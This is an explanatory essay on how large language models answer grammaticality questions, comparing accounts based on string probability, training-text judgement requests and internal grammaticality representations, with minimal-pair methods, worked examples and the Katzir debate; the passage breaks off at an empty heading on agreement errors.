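# How large language models answer questions about grammaticality: their own probabilities or earlier judgement requests

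## Grammaticality judgements and how they are obtained from a language model

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. If you show one the sentence "Every child have studied" and ask "Is this sentence grammatical?", it will usually answer no, which is correct because "every child" needs a singular verb. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 openly available models questions of this kind, and every model did better than chance.

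It is much less clear where the answer comes from. A language model ordinarily assigns probabilities to sentences, and its answer may depend on how improbable this sentence is. But the training text presumably also includes grammar exercises, usage guides and forum threads in which people ask this very question and get replies. A model could have learned to answer from those, or from some other internal sign that a sentence is malformed. Each of these would lead to "no" here, so the correct answer does not show which one the model used. Researchers try to separate them by comparing the probabilities a model gives to sentences with its answers to questions about those sentences.

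### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, describe this probability, P(token | context), as the basic unit of the model's computation. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It produces answers to questions in the same way, so the answer "No" is a token that had a high probability after the words of the question.

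The same numbers give a probability for any whole sentence. Suppose each word of "The dogs bark at night" is one token and a model gives the made-up probabilities below.

| Token | Probability given the preceding words | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
| dogs | 1/512 | 9 |
| bark | 1/32 | 5 |
| at | 1/4 | 2 |
| night | 1/8 | 3 |

Multiplying the middle column gives the string probability, here about 1 in 8.4 million. The right-hand column holds each token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability (to base 2 in this case). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of the sentence is simply the sum, 23 bits. Now replace "bark" with "barks" and let its probability be 1/4,096, or 12 bits. If nothing else changes, the total rises to 30 bits and the string becomes 128 times less probable. (In a real model the figures for "at" and "night" would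 shift a little too.)

Even a grammatical sentence has a tiny probability, because each further token multiplies the total by a number below one. Long sentences are therefore improbable whether or not they are well formed, and rare words have the same effect. No string gets a probability of exactly zero. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, point out that this is desirable, because a useful model has to handle the ungrammatical sentences people write.

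A base model has had only this training in prediction. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a worksheet. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses, often followed by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high score. Hu and Levy's comparison included a base OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation, a related model with supervised fine-tuning, and another with reinforcement learning added. These models are now old, but the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models still holds.

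Both kinds of model output next-token probabilities, so researchers can make the same measurements on both. Instruction-tuned models were later trained on conversations, so with these models researchers must also choose whether to place the test sentence in a conversation. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models and measured the probability of each test sentence as the assistant's reply, after a standard opening instruction and a user's message. A sentence's probability in that setting may differ from its probability with no preceding text.

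### Grammatical, acceptable and likely sentences

Linguists distinguish between the grammaticality, acceptability and likelihood of a sentence, which everyday usage conflates. A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a language. Its acceptability is how good it sounds to a speaker, which depends on grammar, plausibility, length and ease of processing. Its likelihood is how probable it is as a piece of text, which for a language model means the sentence's string probability.

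Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, collect cases in which grammaticality and acceptability differ. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical, with "dog" serving as a verb and the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish", but speakers reject it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" gets high ratings in experiments although it is ill-formed, because "more people" requires a comparison between two numbers of people and "I" does not supply the second. Leivada and Westergaard found that most speakers who accepted the sentence had given it a meaning it does not have, for instance that people have been to Russia more times than the speaker has.

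The standard example of a sentence that is grammatical but unlikely is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from the 1950s. Nobody had any reason to say it, but speakers still recognise it as English, which they don't do for the same words in reverse order. The sentence has since become so famous that its probability in a model's training text must be much higher than it was. Rare words can also make an acceptable sentence unlikely, and this matters more in practice. Hu and colleagues note that "Cordelia went to the store" is just as acceptable as "He went to the store" but much less probable, because few people are called Cordelia.

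Likelihood is the only one of the three properties that can be read directly from a model. Grammaticality cannot be observed directly in people either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Linguistics*, the usual view in the tradition Chomsky founded is that linguists infer grammaticality from acceptability judgements and whatever other evidence they have. Their notation reflects this, with an asterisk before a sentence marking it as ungrammatical and various question marks showing degrees of doubt. Nobody has fixed exactly what the question marks mean.

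### Why linguists ask speakers

Most syntacticians ask people for judgements about sentences, though some linguists would prefer to rely only on what people say and write. Gross explains the reasons for asking in *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*. Collections of real speech contain few of the structurally complicated but grammatical sentences that help to test a theory. They are also poor evidence about what the grammar forbids, since a sentence may be missing only because nobody happened to need it. With judgements, a linguist can test any sentence, change one word, and ask again, which helps to rule out competing explanations for a rejection.

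The method has been fairly reliable, at least on uncontroversial examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which Sprouse and Almeida tested all 469 examples from a syntax textbook on 440 people with no stake in the theory, and at least 98% of the textbook's judgements held up. It is more controversial whether linguists' private judgements are as reliable on newer and subtler examples.

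Song and colleagues treat grammaticality judgements as a long-established use of introspection that can reveal a speaker's implicit knowledge of linguistic rules. Gross thinks they are only partly introspective. A speaker who says that a sentence sounds bad may be describing her own state of mind, but one who calls it unacceptable is talking about the sentence, just as "it is raining" is about the weather and not the speaker's belief. He adds that the causes of these judgements are not well understood even in people. They may include error signals from the system that monitors one's own speech, a failure to understand the sentence, and a feeling of effort.

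The human case is not understood fully enough to serve as a standard for language models, but linguists do assume that a speaker's judgement depends at some point on the same knowledge she uses to speak and understand. The same assumption about a model would be that its answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?" depends on whatever determines the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Researchers can at least measure those probabilities directly, whereas they can't inspect a speaker's knowledge separately from her judgements. This is why Song and colleagues consider grammar a good place to test for introspection in models.

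### Direct measurement with minimal pairs

Direct measurement means comparing the probabilities a model gives to the sentences themselves, without asking it anything. Because length, word choice and subject matter all move string probability, a single figure says little about grammar. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one small feature, one grammatical and the other not. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" are an example. The score is the difference between the two log probabilities,

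log P(The cats annoy Tim) − log P(The cats annoys Tim),

and a positive value counts as a correct result. The size of the difference shows how strongly the model's probabilities favour one sentence.

Hu and colleagues formalise the reasoning. In their account, the probability of a string depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message, and on whether the speaker follows the rules or makes an error in expressing it. If two strings carry practically the same message and only one is grammatical, the message affects both probabilities about equally, so the grammatical string should have the higher probability. The argument depends on how closely the pair is matched and does not justify comparing unrelated sentences.

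The pair about Tim comes from *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which much later work uses. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs each, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Some pairs are as simple as "that chair" and "that chairs". Others are subtler. "The truck has clearly tipped over" is fine, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not, because "ever" needs a setting such as a negation. A program generated the sentences from linguists' templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. The majority choice matched the label 96.4% of the time, and individual choices matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model they tested, gave the higher probability to the right sentence in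 81.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) argues that BLiMP's template sentences are often implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already responded to the first objection, using "Sam ran around some glaciers" as an example. They argued that both sentences in such a pair are equally odd, so the oddity cannot explain a difference between them. This seems right, but it does not address the lack of variety. A model that gets 1,000 nearly identical pairs right may have learned something fairly narrow.

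### Asking the model

The other way to obtain a grammaticality judgement is with a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model a question about a sentence. Two formats are common. A yes/no prompt contains one sentence. Hu and Levy's simplest version reads "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", followed by "Every child has studied" and an instruction to respond with Yes or No. A separate prompt asks the same question about "Every child have studied". A forced-choice prompt asks "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", then lists both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and the model has to respond with a number.

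Instead of generating a reply, researchers often read the probabilities of the possible answer tokens, "Yes" and "No" or "1" and "2", at the point where the reply would begin. This gives a graded result rather than just a verdict, and it works for base models, which might otherwise produce text that doesn't answer the question. Song and colleagues end the prompt with "My answer is" so that the next token is the answer.

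Models can be biased towards one position or one answer, and the scoring has to cancel this bias. In a forced choice, the usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "1" has probability 0.7 and "2" has 0.2 when the grammatical sentence comes first, and that "1" has 0.5 and "2" has 0.4 when it comes second. "1" is more probable both times, so the written replies would choose a different sentence in each order. But the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer is 1.25 in the first order and −0.22 in the second. The average is about 0.5 in favour of the grammatical sentence, so the pair counts as correct.

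Pasternak scores yes/no judgements on the same principle, adding the log probabilities of the two correct answers (Yes to the good sentence, No to the bad one) and checking whether the sum exceeds that of the two wrong answers. A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 after the good sentence and 0.7 after the bad one passes, even though its written reply to both would be "Yes". Accuracy figures for "prompting" can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the researchers used probabilities or written replies.

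These measurements need access to a model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper, and Song and colleagues used only open models for the same reason. Pasternak's models, from the recent Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, have from 600 million to 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Direct comparisons between answers and probabilities therefore use models whose probabilities outsiders can obtain, and mostly leave out the largest commercial systems.

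The two methods will often favour the same sentence in a minimal pair. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that every model it examined gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability on average, so a model that answers correctly is usually also choosing the more probable sentence. But the methods require different abilities. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Its probabilities could reflect the structure of English as well as any other model's, but it could not answer a question about whether a sentence is grammatical.

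## Three explanations of where the answer comes from

An explanation of a model's answer has to name something that would have changed the answer if it had been different. There are three main candidate explanations for the "No" that models give when asked whether "Every child have studied" is grammatical, and each is easiest to state as a claim about what would change that answer.

On the own-distribution account, the answer depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's own tokens. If the training text had been full of phrases like "every child have", the model would have assigned "have" a higher probability after "every child", and would have been more likely to answer "Yes".

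On the earlier-requests account, a model's answer depends on how closely the question resembles judgement questions, labelled examples and rules in its training text. If this is right, removing worksheets and usage guides from that text would change the answer, even if the probabilities of ordinary sentences stayed almost the same.

According to the sentence-representation account, the network internally marks an ungrammatical sentence as ill-formed while processing it. This mark is distinct from the string's probability, and the answer depends on it. If this account is right, erasing the mark without changing the probabilities would change the answer from "No" to "Yes".

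*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests one half of this last account, the hypothesis that models learn to encode grammaticality in their hidden states, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The paper uses base models and mostly leaves prompting aside, so the hypothesis does not cover answers to questions. A model could encode grammaticality and still arrive at its answers in some other way. The sentence-representation account therefore also requires that the model use this encoding to produce its answer.

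### What earlier requests could teach

Judgement questions in the training text could teach a model the form of the answers or their content. Learning the form means learning that a short verdict follows "Is this sentence correct?" and how often that verdict is "no". People presumably ask more often about sentences they already doubt, so "no" may be the more common reply. A different proportion of "no" replies would shift the model's answers in the same direction for every sentence, grammatical or not.

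The content consists of labelled sentences and stated rules, and it affects judgements of particular sentences. If every usage guide had condemned "the data is" while most writers kept using it, the phrase would be about as probable as before, but a model trained on those guides would be more likely to call it ungrammatical. A labelled sentence helps the model judge only that sentence and others like it. If the model can apply rules, a stated rule could also help it judge sentences that nobody has written.

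Some of this material could plausibly appear in training text. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* mentions papers about grammaticality, including the one that introduced BLiMP, and conversations in which people teach or learn a language. The researchers avoided chat models for this reason, but they accept that base models may have been trained on such material too.

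Under the content version, Pasternak writes, a model's judgements might rest on factual knowledge, like knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening, and not on the knowledge it uses to generate text. Linguists could then infer little about the model's command of the language from the accuracy of its judgements. He also offers a second reading, in which a model may use different knowledge to interpret a sentence than to produce one. Prompting would then test something like comprehension, while probabilities would measure something like production. This reading is closer to the sentence-representation account, because the answer would depend on how the network had processed the sentence and not on facts about grammar.

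### Two senses of "its own distribution"

If "distribution" covers everything a model learned from text, the claim that the answer comes from the model's own distribution is trivially true, and no experiment could count against it. Training on text set the model's parameters, and the answer "No" is itself one of the model's predictions. In this sense, the claim would hold even for a model that had memorised a list of sentences with verdicts and had learned nothing else about grammar.

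The own-distribution account uses "distribution" to mean only the model's output probabilities for the tokens of the sentence being judged. This makes the claim testable, because researchers can check whether the model's answers vary with these probabilities.

The choice of which output probabilities to measure still matters, because they depend on the preceding text. Direct measurement presents the sentence without a question, but a model answering a question processes the sentence after the question. In a forced choice, the second sentence also follows a near-copy of itself, so most of its words are easy to predict, even if they would be unlikely were the sentence presented alone.

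Chat formatting also changes the probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is close to zero when a model is nearly certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 on web text without chat formatting. Some of this gap comes from the difference between the texts, but entropy was also lower when the same replies were placed in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. So even if a model's answers agree only loosely with standalone probabilities, they might still depend on the probabilities it computed within the prompt.

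### What the network has available when it answers

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot directly look up the probabilities it has just computed, although the own-distribution account sounds as if it could.

A transformer processes each token at its own position, through a stack of layers called blocks. At every position it keeps a hidden state, which starts as an encoding of the token and which each block then modifies. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) writes h₀ for the starting state and h_L for the state after the last of L blocks. The network gets its prediction for the next token from the final state:

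p = softmax(W_U LN(h_L)).

Here LN rescales the hidden state, the matrix W_U turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose the prompt contains "Every child have studied". At the position of "child", the network computes probabilities for the next token, perhaps 0.05 for "has" and 0.0005 for "have" (both figures are invented). The next word in the prompt is "have", so at the following position the network starts from an encoding of that word, which doesn't include its probability. Likewise, when a model generates text, it receives each token it chose as input without that token's probability.

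Positions exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In each block, a position can use the hidden states that it and earlier positions had after the previous block. For example, block 20 at "have" can use the state of "child" after block 19. But no later position can use the final state h_L of "child", because no block comes after it. The network computes its actual output probabilities from this final state, so later positions can use only earlier versions of the prediction.

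Those earlier versions can be informative. A technique called the logit lens applies the formula above to an intermediate state h_i, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped after block i. The tuned lens first applies a small learned correction. With either one, *The Depth of a Prediction* computes the surprisal of a word w at every layer,

s_i(w) = −Σ_j log p_i(t_j | c, t_<j),

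where t_j are the tokens that make up the word and c is the preceding text. This is a calculation by an outside researcher, and the network need not perform anything like it. For an answer to depend on improbability, the hidden states would have to record how unexpected each token was when it arrived, and the position where the answer begins would have to draw on that record.

There is good evidence that this record exists in at least one model. G. and Lindsey grouped the hidden states at layer 21 of Llama-3.1-70B by how surprising the latest token had been, and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, in both the base and the instruction-tuned version. The network also uses this record. When the researchers pushed hidden states towards the averages for surprising tokens, the model's next predictions became more spread out, and pushing towards the averages for unsurprising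 tokens narrowed them.

The relative change in entropy at the next position was roughly proportional to (S − H)/H, apart from a constant that depended on the formatting, where S is the surprisal of a token and H is the entropy of the model's prediction for that token. H is the average surprisal expected under the model's own prediction, so the ratio measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. A wrong verb form where the model had a strong expectation would probably score highly, while an unusual noun in a place where hundreds of nouns could stand may not.

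It is less clear that the model uses the record of surprise when it answers questions about a text. G. and Lindsey gave the same model requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", sometimes supplied the opening words of the reply themselves ("Haggis is"), and had the model report whether someone had done so. They could reverse the report by replacing the information stored at the positions of the user's words. When they kept only the part of this change along the directions for surprise and entropy, the report stayed the same, and the rest of the change reproduced the whole effect. This task differs from judging grammar, since the model has to compare an intended topic with the one that appeared. Still, the record of surprise affects the model's predictions here and has no apparent effect on what it reports about the text.

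Other explicit reports seem to depend on earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word such as "bread" into a model's reply. When they also inserted an internal pattern for that word at earlier positions, the model reported the word as intentional. Of the several models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4 showed this effect most clearly. The visible text alone did not determine these reports, so the kind of link that the own-distribution account needs is possible in principle.

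Judging a whole sentence also requires combining information from all its tokens. Wang and colleagues tested whether a linear formula could recover a sentence's average log probability per token from the hidden state at its last token. In six base models, the formula accounted for 51% to 68% of the variation between sentences. The hidden state at the end of a sentence therefore contains a rough estimate of something close to string probability. The same states also contain information about grammaticality, so a network could base its answer on either.

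### How the accounts combine

Every account needs some of what the earlier-requests account describes. Whether a model's internal signal records surprise or ill-formedness, the model has to learn from somewhere that "No" is the reply to a question about a malformed sentence. The model that Hu and colleagues imagine, which has never encountered the word "grammatical", might have the signal without having learned to report it. An ordinary model may get the signal from predicting ordinary text and learn from earlier requests to turn it into "Yes" or "No".

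Training could easily produce such a combination. When a model learns to predict the replies in a grammar exercise, any internal signal that correlates with the right reply will help. Signals of surprise and of ill-formedness both correlate with it, so the model could learn to use either or a blend, alongside whatever rules it has picked up. The explanations therefore differ on why the model judges one sentence grammatical and another not, but they are all compatible with the reply's form coming from earlier requests.

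The mark and the probabilities may not be independent either. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* leaves open the possibility that representations of grammaticality affect string probability. If they do, a sentence with the mark would tend to get both a low probability and a "No", and answers would correlate with probabilities even if they never depended on them. Such a correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the own-distribution account than it seems.

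It is also unclear where the mark would come from. One proposal about a similar mark for truth is that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones, so tracking truth helps a model predict text. Perhaps texts with one grammatical mistake usually contain more, and tracking mistakes helps in the same way. The paper suggests checking this in models with public training data. It also raises the possibility that texts about grammar contributed, in which case earlier judgement requests would have helped create the mark.

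### Three sentences and the answers they should get

Here are three sentences of nine words each, so length does not matter:

- "The price of the tickets have gone up again." This is a common error. The verb should agree with "price", but "tickets" stands next to it.
- "The yak near the turnips has outgrown its cardigan." This is correct, and probably nobody has needed it before.
- "More people have been to Russia than I have." This is the textbook example, ill-formed although it sounds fine.

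Suppose a model gives the three sentences log probabilities (base 2) of −42, −88 and −36. All the figures here are invented. In the framework of Hu and colleagues, each error adds a penalty of about log(ε/K) to the log probability of the message, where ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of different errors possible at that point. In the tickets sentence, suppose the message contributes −38 and the error −4. The yak sentence has no errors, so its whole −88 comes from the message.

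The simplest own-distribution account uses a cut-off, say −60 for nine words. The tickets and Russia sentences pass and the yak sentence fails. A more careful version compares the sentence with its nearest variant. The tickets sentence would get −38 with "has", which is more probable than the version in the prompt, so the answer is "No". The yak sentence would drop to −95 with "have", so the original is better and the answer is "Yes". The Russia sentence has no coherent message, so there is no correct version to compare it with, and it passes because nothing in it is improbable. A network would not need to compute the variants in full, because a record of how far each token's probability fell below what was expected might work nearly as well.

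On the earlier-requests account, a model that had learned the form of judgement requests but none of the content would give all three sentences the same answer. A model that had also learned the content would reject the tickets sentence, because usage guides explain that mistake, and the Russia sentence, because linguists have published that judgement. The yak sentence resembles no labelled example, so a model that relied on such examples would give its habitual answer, while a model that applied the agreement rule would accept the sentence.

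Anyone who holds the sentence-representation account has to say when the mark appears. It might appear for the tickets sentence but not for the Russia sentence, even though most speakers accept both, because an internal mark need not match linguists' judgements.

| Account | Tickets (ungrammatical) | Yak (grammatical) | Russia (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own distribution, fixed cut-off | Yes | No | Yes |
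| Own distribution, compared with nearest variant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier requests, form only | Habitual answer | Habitual answer | Habitual answer |
| Earlier requests, with content | No | Yes if the model applies rules, otherwise habitual answer | No |
| Sentence representation | No | Yes | Yes |

The cut-off version is easy to tell apart from the others, but the version that compares variants gives the same three answers as the sentence-representation account. The only single sentences that would separate these two are those with a mistake that is more probable than its correction. For such a sentence, the comparison gives "Yes" and the sentence-representation account gives "No". Otherwise, researchers would have to change something inside the network to tell the two apart.

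### What each account predicts

In the table below, a twin, or seed variant, is a copy of a model trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The two copies' probabilities differ only slightly. Song and colleagues reason that if a model's answers depend on its own probabilities, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match its twin's. Comparing unrelated models would not be enough, because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other, and that alone could produce a better match.

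The twin test also bears on whether the word "introspection" fits. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition that requires neither immediacy nor privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) require privileged self-access, which means the model must access its own states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. The own-distribution account is a claim about what causes the answer, and it could be true under either definition.

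An unfamiliar grammar is one that the training text cannot have covered, such as an invented language that the prompt introduces through unlabelled examples. Pasternak's experiments on emphasis did something similar on a small scale. English speakers distinguish "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" from "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", and writers can mark the stress with capitals or italics. Pasternak replaced these markers with random strings of three to five symbols, so that the stressed word appeared as "$:#swam#:$". No usage guide explains that notation, though it still marks English stress.

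Researchers could build the model that Hu and colleagues imagined by training one on text with the judgement requests removed. They would give it a little practice in the answer format, then test it on kinds of error that the practice left out. The last row of the table covers edits like those of G. and Lindsey, made while a model answers a question about grammar.

| Test | Own-distribution account | Earlier-requests account | Sentence-representation account |
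|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences where probability and grammar part | Answers follow probability, at least where an error is more probable than its correction | Correct where a rule or labelled example applies, habitual answer elsewhere | Answers follow the mark, whatever the probability |
| Reworded questions | The share of "Yes" may shift, but the ranking of the sentences stays about the same | The ranking changes too, depending on which texts the wording resembles | The ranking stays about the same |
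| Twin models | Answers match the model's own probabilities better than the twin's | No better match with its own | No better match, unless the mark also affects the probabilities |
| Unfamiliar grammars | Answers follow the probabilities the model assigns after the examples | Habitual answers, or rules carried over from familiar languages | Accurate only if the mark extends to the new grammar |
| Training text without judgement requests | Accurate after brief practice, including on kinds of error the practice left out | Accurate only on the kinds of error practised | Accurate after brief practice, if the mark forms without such text |
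| Edits to hidden states | Changing the record of surprise changes the answer | Neither surprise nor the mark has much effect; removing a stored rule or verdict does | Changing the mark changes the answer while the record of surprise stays fixed |

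## Sentences whose probability and grammaticality disagree

A model that judged grammaticality only by a string's probability would make recognisable mistakes. In lecture slides, Futrell (2026) gives the probabilities that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns to some unrelated sentences. "Snails died the old" is ungrammatical and gets about 2⁻⁴⁹. "The ancient crustaceans expired" is grammatical but gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, which makes it about 64 times less probable. Any cut-off low enough to accept the second sentence also accepts the first, and a cut-off between the two gets both wrong.

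To predict where else such a model should fail, one has to know what goes into a string's probability besides grammar.

### The message and the error

Hu and colleagues treat every sentence in a body of text as the result of two steps. Somebody has a message m to express, and then either expresses it according to the rules of the language (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The same string can come about in several ways, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

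P(s) = Σ_{m,g} P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m).

Here P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m, P(g | m) is the probability of expressing it correctly or incorrectly, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the string s results. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct string. Because "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" would otherwise be two correct strings for one message, Hu and colleagues count the choice of phrasing as part of the message. A string is grammatical if it is the correct string for some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

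Let ε and K again be the chance of an error and the number of possible errors. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical string comes from its own message m*, which gives

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m*) ≈ P(m*).

An ungrammatical string s′ has no message of its own. It gets its probability from messages whose correct form is one error away. (Messages further away contribute as well, but each extra error multiplies their share by another ε/K, so Hu and colleagues drop them.) If m* is the only likely message nearby, then

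P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) P(m*), and so P(s)/P(s′) ≈ K/ε.

The message has dropped out of the ratio. This is the justification for minimal pairs.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ε is 1/100 and K is 10, so an error lowers a sentence's probability by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. The sentences are adapted from an example by Hu and colleagues, and all figures are base-2 logarithms.

| Sentence | Message | Error | Total |
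|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the store himself | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| He went to the store herself (ungrammatical) | −30 | −10 | −40 |
| Cordelia went to the store herself | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| Cordelia went to the store himself (ungrammatical) | −45 | −10 | −55 |

In each pair, the grammatical sentence is 10 bits more probable than the ungrammatical one, even though one message is much rarer than the other. But the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" is 5 bits more probable than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself."

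Hu and colleagues expected the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair to rise and fall together, because the sentences share a message. If probability reflected grammar alone, every ungrammatical string would instead have a probability near zero. In data that included English and Chinese pairs, the two log probabilities correlated strongly, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences' meanings differed more. It also held in collections that include implausible sentences.

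Two strings that differ by only one word can still express messages with different probabilities. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon far more often than about several, so the ungrammatical string gets most of its probability from the more common message. Hu and colleagues count "The moon emerge" and "The moons emerge" as a minimal pair in their toy example, although this fits poorly with their requirement that the ungrammatical string should very probably express the same message as the grammatical one. A model that judged "The moon emerge" by comparison would therefore have to compare it with the most probable of the similar grammatical sentences.

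### Why no threshold works

With the same approximations, a grammatical sentence with message m_g beats an ungrammatical one with message m_u when

log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) > log ε − log K.

In the invented example, the right-hand side is −10 bits, so the grammatical sentence can have a message up to about 1,000 times less probable than the other's and still be the more probable sentence. That margin is large for the two sentences of a pair but very small for unrelated sentences, whose messages can easily differ in probability by factors of billions.

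Researchers measure how well a score separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose the log probabilities of messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 bits, and each error lowers a sentence's log probability by 10 bits. The model then gives every grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart, but the AUC for all the sentences pooled together is only about 0.68.

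Hu and colleagues found this combination in GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B. Both chose the right sentence in about 80% of English pairs, but the AUC for the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75. Wang and colleagues report a similar gap for Dutch, where four models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families gave the right sentence the higher average log probability in 75% to 86% of pairs, but the AUC was only 0.58 to 0.63. On a Russian collection without pairs, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.47, so the ungrammatical sentences tended to score slightly higher, which can happen if they express more ordinary messages than the grammatical ones.

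More generally, if any language model gives an ungrammatical string a raw probability p above zero, that string is more probable than all but a finite number of grammatical sentences. At most 1/p strings can be at least as probable as it is, because the probabilities of all strings add up to at most one. But a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is always a longer one.

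A model can write almost flawless text even though its probabilities separate good and bad sentences poorly. Hu and colleagues find this counterintuitive and relate it to theoretical results in which generating sentences of a language is possible under much broader conditions than identifying the language. Part of the explanation is simpler. How often a model writes an ungrammatical string depends on the total probability of all such strings, which is about 1% in the invented example. So many grammatical strings share the other 99% that some of them are individually less probable than a common error.

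### The dispute over what this means

Leivada, Dentella and Günther argued in 2024 that if string probability reveals grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also argued that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a second sentence for comparison differs from people. They objected to studies that score people on single sentences and models on pairs, because this holds the two to different standards.

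Hu and colleagues reply that we should expect the overlap from any system whose probabilities reflect messages as well as grammar, even one that has learned the grammar well. They also think a fair test has to suit the system being tested. Their more useful evidence comes from sentence pairs in articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a linguistics journal. After they removed the least similar pairs, the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities correlated with the difference between their ratings by English speakers, even though the speakers had rated each sentence on its own, on a seven-point scale.

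I think both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions.

The reply defends minimal pairs as a test of what a model has learned about grammar, but concedes that no cut-off on string probability amounts to a grammaticality judgement. This concession matters when a model answers a yes/no question about one sentence, because a model that answers such questions well must be using something better than a cut-off.

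People can tell that some things are unlikely but correct and others likely but incorrect. Katzir (2023) argues in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* that language models cannot, because any attempt they make to judge a sentence "is based on likelihood". This is a very strong form of the view that models answer questions about grammaticality from their own probabilities, and Katzir offers it as a criticism.

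Katzir's evidence is an exchange with GPT-4 from April 2023. He gave it the opening "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday ..." and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. GPT-4 chose "are", which is ungrammatical because the subject is one duck. But "are" and "destroys" differ in frequency and meaning as well as in number, so they are far from a minimal pair. The phrase "better next word" could also be read as a question about likelihood. GPT-4 explained that "are" could describe the horses, so it may have picked the wrong subject. He reports no probabilities for either word.

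Another of Katzir's examples fits his claim less well. English allows a phrase such as "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about", in which both "met" and "about" lack an object. If only one of them lacks an object, the phrase is ungrammatical. Katzir gave GPT-4 a sentence with both objects missing, and it preferred an ungrammatical version in which John will talk to Ed "about his new idea", on the grounds that this was clearer and more informative. That version has three more words, and each added word tends to lower a string's probability, so it is not obvious that the wrong answer followed probability.

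Katzir says that he means these exchanges only as illustrations, and that better performance from later models would not affect his point. This holds if his point is only that every reply is a likely continuation, which is trivial. But his conclusion needs the claim that a model's answers follow the likelihood of the words it is judging, and that claim can be tested. The disagreement about probabilities is also narrower than it looks, because Hu and colleagues note that Fox and Katzir have elsewhere accepted that probability sometimes aligns with grammaticality closely enough to be informative.

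### Agreement errors

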